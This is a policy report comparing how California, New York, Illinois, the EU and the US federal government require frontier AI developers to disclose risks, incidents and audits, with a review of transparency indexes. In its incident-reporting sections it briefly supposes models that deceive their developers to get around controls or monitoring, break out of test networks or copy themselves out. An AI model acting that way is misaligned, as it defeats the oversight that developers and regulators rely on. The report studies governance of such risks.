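Historical cases can follow a large company that hides a danger for decades, which experiments can't do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses the tobacco industry as one such case. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful. In public they stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product". They also lobbied to keep the first compulsory warning, in 1966, to a single line on the packet. Lawsuits eventually made their documents public. In 1998 the four largest companies reached a settlement with 52 states and territories that required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

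Oil companies had good forecasts of global warming by the 1980s. A Stanford engineer told a private task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the danger.

Unravelling requires a sceptical public, but the tobacco and oil companies made people less sceptical of their industries by spreading doubt. These cases can't show how common such behaviour is, because we only know about concealment that somebody has exposed. The California report says it isn't suggesting that AI companies share the motives of tobacco or oil companies, and it notes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks.

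AI risks are also easier to conceal than those of smoking and climate change, which scientists could study without the companies' help. By the 1960s, they had enough evidence to contradict the tobacco industry. Outside researchers can test AI models that are on sale, but not those that only the developer's staff use. The report concludes that policymakers should trust the industry's expertise but have somebody independent verify its claims.

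### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a similar California bill, the auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must describe the methods, any important departures from the law and how the auditor handled conflicts of interest. State officials can read the full report, and the developer gives the public a summary.

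California has focused on deciding who is fit to be an auditor. Legislators removed a clause from SB 53 that would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, an announcement from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The July version of SB 813 set up a commission to write standards for audits and procedures for suspending bad auditors, but it didn't require any company to have an audit. Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

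Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that developers be required to work with outside evaluators who have no financial interest in them. The evaluators would see the unredacted risk report and publish a review of it, including any disagreement about the level of risk. Anthropic suggested paying the evaluators from government or pooled funds. A draft federal bill from the same month would require developers to hire a licensed auditor twice a year.

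| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but very little |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | The developer | State officials can read the report |
| California's SB 813 (July version) and AB 1405 | Whoever wants the audit | Whoever wants the audit | The state can suspend an auditor |
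| Federal draft | The developer, from licensed auditors | The developer | A federal centre, which can revoke licences |
| Anthropic's proposal | The developer | Government or pooled funds | Possibly a licensing body |

The Illinois arrangement is much like Gujarat's old one, in which rules about competence and misconduct did little to stop false reports. Anthropic's proposal changes who pays the evaluator but still lets the developer choose the evaluator. An evaluator who wants to be chosen again next year has a reason to be lenient even if the developer isn't paying.

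AI auditors may still do better than Gujarat's, because there are few of them, their clients are famous, and one exposed failure could ruin an auditor's reputation. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can matter more in a market with only a few auditors, but they note that it hasn't reliably kept American auditing honest.

Copying Gujarat's reforms would also be difficult. The state had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while business groups in California described the market for AI audits as "virtually non-existent". Random assignment does little when only two or three auditors are qualified. A new auditor also needs months to understand a developer's systems, and each change of auditor gives more people access to the developer's secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. A regulator could therefore choose the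 auditor and keep it for several years.

Repeat checks would be easier for AI models in one way, because a stored copy of a model stays the same between visits, while a factory's smoke doesn't. A second team could rerun a sample of the hacking tests and compare the scores. But nobody has an instrument that measures the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe, the way an engineering college can measure smoke, so two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether that risk is "low". Paying evaluators for accuracy might work for test scores, but probably not for the overall judgement that readers care about most.

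Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that sometimes cut off a factory's electricity. The Illinois audit checks whether a developer obeyed the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, so an auditor could truthfully pass a company that fully followed a weak framework. If the dirtiest plants in Gujarat improved because they feared being shut down, honest audits of AI developers may change little unless somebody acts on the findings.

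Another option is to put evaluators inside the companies, as nuclear regulators put inspectors in power plants. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would do this with government staff. Evaluators on site could notice things missing from reports, such as a test that the company decided not to run. But they would also share offices with the people they were judging. Duflo and colleagues cite work by psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Resident evaluators would need an employer other than the company and would probably need to change postings every few years.

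### Protecting employees who report a danger

Employees may know about a danger before auditors do. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some of them from retaliation. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that they can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken SB 53.

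The main criticism is that the law covers too few people. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the serious events that developers must report to the state. A technician who notices that somebody has switched off a monitor might not qualify, because handling those risks isn't the technician's job. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Tech Policy Press calls this definition of covered employees "quite narrow" and also criticises the law for lacking proper remedies and a time limit for claims. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened other safeguards.

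A simple calculation shows why the number of protected people matters. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by hiding a bad test result and lose $500 million if it became public. Hiding the result is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 10%. Suppose also that twenty employees know about the result, and that protection raises each one's chance of reporting it from 0.25% to 1%.

| Employees with protection | Chance that at least one reports | Does hiding the result pay? |
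|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | Yes |
| The 5 on the safety team | 8.4% | Yes |
| All 20 | 18.2% | No |

The figures are invented and based on the assumption that each employee decides independently, but they show how protecting only the safety team could leave the company's decision unchanged. Wider protection also has drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that covering contractors may require developers to set up more reporting channels, and that companies have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets.

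SB 53 protects whistleblowers more strongly when a company has broken the law than when it has only done something dangerous. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out that the law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that whistleblower protections apply when a company breaks such a rule. An employee who reports a false statement doesn't have to show that disaster is likely. Staff outside the safety team are probably protected in these cases too, because California's general law on reporting illegal conduct isn't limited to safety staff. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an employee can now report a model release that violates the framework as a breach of the law.

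The harder case is an employee who sees a danger that breaks no rule. If she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will escape and cause a catastrophe, she can't be sure that a court would call the danger "substantial". Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections aren't good enough as written, but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. For example, the Attorney General could publish examples of dangers that count as "substantial". Without such guidance, employees who misjudge what the law covers could lose their jobs.

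SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests. This protects the employees and any sensitive details, but the public may hear about a danger only if the authorities decide to act or speak. Each year, the Attorney General could publish the number of reports, the general type of danger in each, and what the state did about it, without identifying the employees.

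## What the law requires AI developers to report

California's SB 53 relies mainly on developers to report on themselves, with whistleblowers as a backstop. Developers report some information in public documents and some confidentially to the state. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar arrangements but divide information differently between the public and regulators. California's officials receive almost no information about a released model that isn't also public, while the EU's regulator should receive nearly all of the developer's relevant test results.

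### What California's developers must publish

According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, the Legislature passed the law because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The duties depend on a company's size. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

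A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a capability is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with its reasons. The developer sets the danger thresholds and safeguards, but California can penalise it for breaking its own framework.

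Every frontier developer that releases a model must also publish a transparency report stating the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. Only large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A company with $400 million in revenue could therefore release a model as good at hacking as Astra and publish nothing about the danger. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

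Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than the vague promises in some safety frameworks, because readers can see that something is missing and roughly why. But large developers only have to publish summaries of their assessments. A company that leaves an unfavorable result out of a summary hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

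The ban on false or misleading statements limits how selectively a company can report, although it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A summary that reported three reassuring tests and left out a fourth, alarming one could well be misleading, but nobody could prove it without knowing about the fourth test.

### What only California's officials see

The transparency report doesn't cover models used only inside the company, because the duty to report begins when the developer makes a model available to others. For internal use, large developers must send summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are due every three months by default, but a developer can set another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office in writing, without needing its approval.

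The developer has to send a summary of "any assessment", so how much the state learns depends on how often the developer assesses its internal models. A developer that commits in its framework to one assessment a year may have nothing new to send in the other three quarters.

The office must limit access to these summaries to staff who need to know. The summaries and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from public-records requests. The office can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. SB 53 doesn't mention passing them to other developers, or to the hospitals and electricity companies that might need to protect themselves. The warning from Davis-Besse reached the nuclear regulator but not the operators at Three Mile Island, and California could repeat that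 mistake.

From 1 January 2027, the office must report to the Legislature and the Governor every year on the incidents it has reviewed, in anonymised and combined form. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees. If the office reviewed two incidents in a year, the combined figures might show little more than that number. They wouldn't show whether one incident was far more dangerous than the other. The nuclear regulator learns this about precursors by analysing each one separately.

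### Which events count as critical safety incidents

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

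California's law exempts most of what the nuclear industry would call precursors to an accident, because an incident that harms nobody can be reportable only if the model deceived someone. If a foreign intelligence service copied Astra's weights and nobody was hurt, OpenAI wouldn't have to report the theft to California, even though the thieves would then have a model with expert hacking skills and without its safeguards. A developer also wouldn't have to report a model that broke out of its test network, as long as it deceived nobody and caused no injury.

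Developers may not have to report some deaths either. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack a hospital's computers and two patients die. The developer probably doesn't have to report the attack, because nobody accessed or changed the weights, the model followed its users' instructions, and two deaths are far below the threshold of more than 50 in the definition of catastrophic risk. However, a court might decide that a catastrophic risk can materialise on a smaller scale.

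SB 53's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which covers theft of the weights that leads to damage to or loss of property, as well as death or injury. An employee could therefore be protected because she works on preventing thefts that her employer wouldn't have to report.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The form doesn't have to include the cause or the safeguards that worked, though both would help another company prevent a repeat. Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only the reports from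 developers.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement for most of it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement brought the act much closer to SB 53. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the earlier version, in which a reportable "safety incident" included events that merely suggested a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to the weights or a model acting without a user's request. That version would have covered many near misses. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law has lower fines than the original proposal and does not require outside audits.

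The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. The differences are in how officials receive and use the reports:

- Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that it happened or know enough to reasonably believe that it did.
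- A developer that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the state's agreement.
- The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic. California asks only how the developer "approaches" it.
- Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and pay for the office's work.
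- The office can add reporting requirements by regulation, including for information about what happened after an incident.

When a reporting deadline starts may matter more than how long it is. Suppose a developer has good reason to suspect an incident on 5 March and confirms it on 20 March. The developer must report it to New York by 8 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. If discovery means confirmation, the California report isn't due until 4 April, almost four weeks after the New York one. With a short deadline, early reports will sometimes be wrong, but both states let developers amend them.

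Illinois also has a 72-hour deadline. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same definitions and takes effect on the same day as New York's law. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor don't begin until January 2028. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to compare companies. State officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the developer may redact their copy, so they may not see everything the auditor saw.

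Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, argues that the three states have together set a national standard in practice, since developers will operate their models in all of them. That is probably true of published documents, because a company has little reason to write three safety frameworks. It also means that a gap in California's definition of an incident now exists in all three states. Each developer will also send summaries of its internal assessments to three offices, which makes a leak more likely.

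### What Europe's AI Office receives

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model from hackers and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*). The Code of Practice turns these broad requirements into detailed steps a company can follow to show compliance. Signing the code is voluntary, and a company can show compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

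The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's threshold within a few years, and ask the Commission to focus on the most advanced ones.

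The main document is the Model Report, which a company gives to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would stop holding;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran each test and drew out the model's abilities;
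- at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- the safeguards and security measures, including the limitations of the safeguards;
- available reports from outside evaluators;
- how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how its more advanced models may differ.

Random examples are a good idea because a company could otherwise choose flattering ones. Stating the conditions an argument depends on is also useful. If a developer writes that its argument depends on a monitor catching most attacks, the AI Office knows which failure to ask about.

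The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that an interim version explains the decision to go ahead. The company must update the report when something, such as a near miss, seriously undermines the report's justification. It must also generally update the reports for its most capable models on sale at least every six months.

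The public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. California is stricter about publication. Large developers there must publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments whether or not they think publication would reduce the risk.

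The Code covers more kinds of harm than SB 53. Companies have to consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's lists of things to consider include discriminatory bias, the number of businesses that use a model and the danger of chain reactions. A Model Report could therefore include some of the factors that Barrett and colleagues listed in 2022 and that California's definition leaves out. But the company is still describing its own model, and neither the Code nor the state laws require a hospital or an electricity company to report which models it depends on, so officials will have only partial information about correlated failures.

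For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines by type of harm, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved or reasonably likely to have been:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

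The Code allows more time to report a death than a breach, which can spread to other organisations while officials wait for a report. It also covers incidents to which the model contributed only indirectly. The developer would have to report the two deaths in the hospital example within ten days, and the theft of Astra's weights within five.

The initial report covers what happened, who was harmed, the chain of events and what the company plans to do. Updates are due at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days after that. In November 2025 the Commission published a template with matching fields, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. These reports resemble nuclear event reports much more than California's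 short description does.

A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own. The AI Office may learn of one from an updated Model Report, or as part of a pattern connected with an incident that caused harm.

All this detail creates a security risk. Someone who stole the AI Office's files might learn how to draw out a dangerous model's full capabilities and where its safeguards fail, whereas California's files should contain only summaries. The AI Office also needs staff who can understand what it receives. The Code's chairs recommended that the Office's safety unit grow to 100 people, and that the Commission pay more and hire faster to compete with employers such as AISI.

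### The four laws compared

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 | EU AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
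| Content | Framework, transparency report, internal-use summaries, critical safety incidents | The same, plus registration | The same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Framework, Model Report, serious incidents |
| Official recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, for some incidents, national authorities |
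| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same as New York | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm |
| Deadline for other reports | Transparency report by release; internal-use summaries every three months or on the developer's own schedule | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Much the same as New York | Model Report by release, with updates |
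| Public information | Framework, transparency report; yearly combined figures on incidents from 2027 | The same, with yearly figures from 2028 and a list of registered developers | The same as New York, with yearly figures by 2029 and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to manage risk |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal limits, with an explanation | The same | The same | For the public, commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards; for the AI Office, only what national security law requires |
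| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU figure comes from The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At Anthropic's rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, California's maximum fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while 3% of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion. The state fines apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but none of the three laws sets a fine for them if they fail to.

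The laws treat the same events differently. Suppose a large developer finishes a model with Astra's abilities in January, uses it internally until June and then releases it worldwide. In August somebody steals the weights, but nobody is hurt.

In the spring, officials in the three states should receive a confidential summary of the risk from internal use. The AI Office may know only what the developer wrote about its plans in the report on its previous model. In June, the American public can read a summary of the tests, while the AI Office gets the full results. In August, the AI Office hears about the theft within five days. No law in the table requires the developer to tell the three states or the public. Investors might learn about the theft first, if the company has listed its shares and decides that the theft is material.

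### What the federal government learns

President Biden's 2023 order required developers to test their models and report to the US government until President Trump revoked it, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The state laws still use the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

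In June 2026 Trump signed an order that gives officials access to the model itself instead of a report about it. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* says that agencies set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and deciding which ones are "covered frontier models". They also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the government helps to choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, and developers get protection for their secrets and intellectual property, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

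Testing a model directly is the best check on a developer's claims, and a classified process suits details that would help attackers. But the order's tests concern hacking, so they might not reveal whether a model could help with a biological weapon. The public also learns very little. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials wouldn't publish information about how the framework works. The government could describe the general kinds of test it runs and say how many models it has examined without helping attackers.

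The secrecy is harder to defend if the framework isn't really voluntary. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls this licensing in practice. If officials can keep a model off the market without publishing their criteria, outsiders can't tell whether they acted because of a danger or for some other reason.

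On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives reports from all three.

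The accord creates a good deal of reporting to each company's own directors, but no new legal duty to inform regulators or the public. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, which might help them learn from one another's mistakes.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. A director who reads an alarming audit can demand changes, but directors answer to shareholders, who bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

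Congress was considering three major proposals on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as revised, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A regulator that can withhold approval could probably get better information than any of the state offices, because a developer waiting to release a model has a strong reason to answer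 questions.

A federal reporting rule could also reduce what state officials learn about incidents. All three state laws let officials accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if it is at least as strict as their own. New York would still require companies to send it a copy of each report when they send the report to the federal government. California would not require a copy, so its emergency office might no longer hear directly about incidents at companies based in the state.

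### Whether disclosure is enough

A developer can comply with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model, as long as it describes the danger honestly and follows its own framework. California's officials can't use the law to stop the release or demand a particular safeguard. The Legislature acknowledged this limit in its findings, writing that safety would "depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

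Critics can also argue that the law discourages precise promises. Suppose one company promises in its framework not to release a model with Astra's skills until an outside team has tried and failed to break its safeguards, while another promises to "consider appropriate mitigations". Only the first company has made a promise that a prosecutor could easily show it had broken. It can weaken the promise later, but it must then publish its reasons, which might embarrass it, a risk the second company avoids by being vague from the start.

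The main defence of this approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. It argues that if governments regulate AI before they have enough evidence, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the companies' reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

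The argument about timing is persuasive because a duty to describe risks goes out of date more slowly than a list of required tests. A detailed law written in 2024 might have required tests that 2026 models would pass easily, or that no longer measured anything dangerous.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It protects some whistleblowers, bans false statements and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't give the emergency office an express power to test a model, inspect a company's records or demand the full assessment behind a summary. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step. They write that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models, must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

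Experience in other sectors partly supports the critics. The water reports in Massachusetts and the audits in Gujarat worked alongside binding legal limits, so a bad result showed that someone had broken the law. The Toxics Release Inventory set no limits, and part of the improvement it recorded was probably not real.

The EU's approach falls between disclosure and direct regulation. CSET argues that the Code's safety chapter sets a minimum standard of risk management that goes far beyond what companies did before. A company that follows it must decide whether its model's risks are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can see the test results and restrict the model's sale.

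The states may still have been right to start with disclosure, but these laws are mainly supposed to produce evidence, so the quality of that evidence matters a great deal. If California's first yearly report lists no critical safety incidents, legislators won't be able to tell whether developers had a safe year or had break-outs and thefts that the definition leaves out. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards, but this requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

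## What AI developers have disclosed, according to reviews of their documents

California's first annual incident report isn't due until 2027, and most of what companies send to the EU's AI Office is confidential. Outsiders can still study what developers publish, and four research projects have scored it since 2025. They find that developers describe what their models can do more readily than they explain how they looked for dangers. One also finds that developers often loosen their safety promises without pointing out the change.

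### A hundred questions for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what each one discloses, mostly about its main model. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and water. Another 30 cover the model itself, including tests, safeguards and release. The remaining 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and whether the company discloses security incidents.

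Seven companies filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, from public documents. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney got 14. Companies earned about 27% of the points for disclosing what went into their models and just under half in each of the other two groups. According to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they do to reduce them.

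Most companies published the results of risk tests, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Without this information, readers can't tell whether a model has a skill or has memorised the answers. OpenAI was worried about this overlap in Astra's case, so it built a private hacking test.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this exaggerates the change because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the researchers added companies that disclose little. Still, six companies that were in both editions scored lower in 2025: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Part of the decline came from companies disclosing less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published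 its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was high.

A company's total score on the index is a poor guide to how well it reports catastrophic risks. Only ten of the questions cover the model's risks and built-in safeguards, so a company could ignore all ten and still score 90. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the project's results page, shows that they earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models. A business customer such as a bank may well ask where the training data came from, but it has less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon.

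Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for the same information about the six companies that didn't submit reports. On an average of 13 questions per company, the agent found information that the researchers had missed, and on an average of eight, it missed information that they had found. Some disclosures are evidently so scattered that experts can miss them after weeks of searching, and a hospital's IT department would have little chance of finding them.

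### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks with governments and one another, and protect their model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had kept its promise.

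The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The results on sharing information were uneven:

| Question | Companies with the point, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
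| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

The two companies in the last row were OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. All sixteen companies belonged to a consortium run by the institute. A promise to join a forum is easy to keep, and membership shows little about what members tell each other. The researchers found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government confidential information.

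Even OpenAI got no point for reporting its models' limitations. This fits the laboratory experiment in which people disclosed good news and withheld bad news, since a list of capabilities, unlike a list of limitations, helps to sell a model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which almost all leading developers report capability benchmarks but few report results on responsible AI tests.

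Companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. A zero may reflect a lack of disclosure rather than poor security, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their defences. But each criterion on weight security was met by at least one company, so Wang and colleagues think the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

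Some points meant very little. Companies averaged 92% on watermarking, which marks AI-generated images and sound so that people can recognise them, partly because companies that made no image or sound models got full marks. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the answers, largely because the promises were vague. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

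The study also can't show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%, but the first seven may already have been more careful. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as keeping them, and that companies publish the evidence, perhaps within six months.

### Experts' grades for nine companies

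The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practices as well as disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not all of them graded every area. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F.

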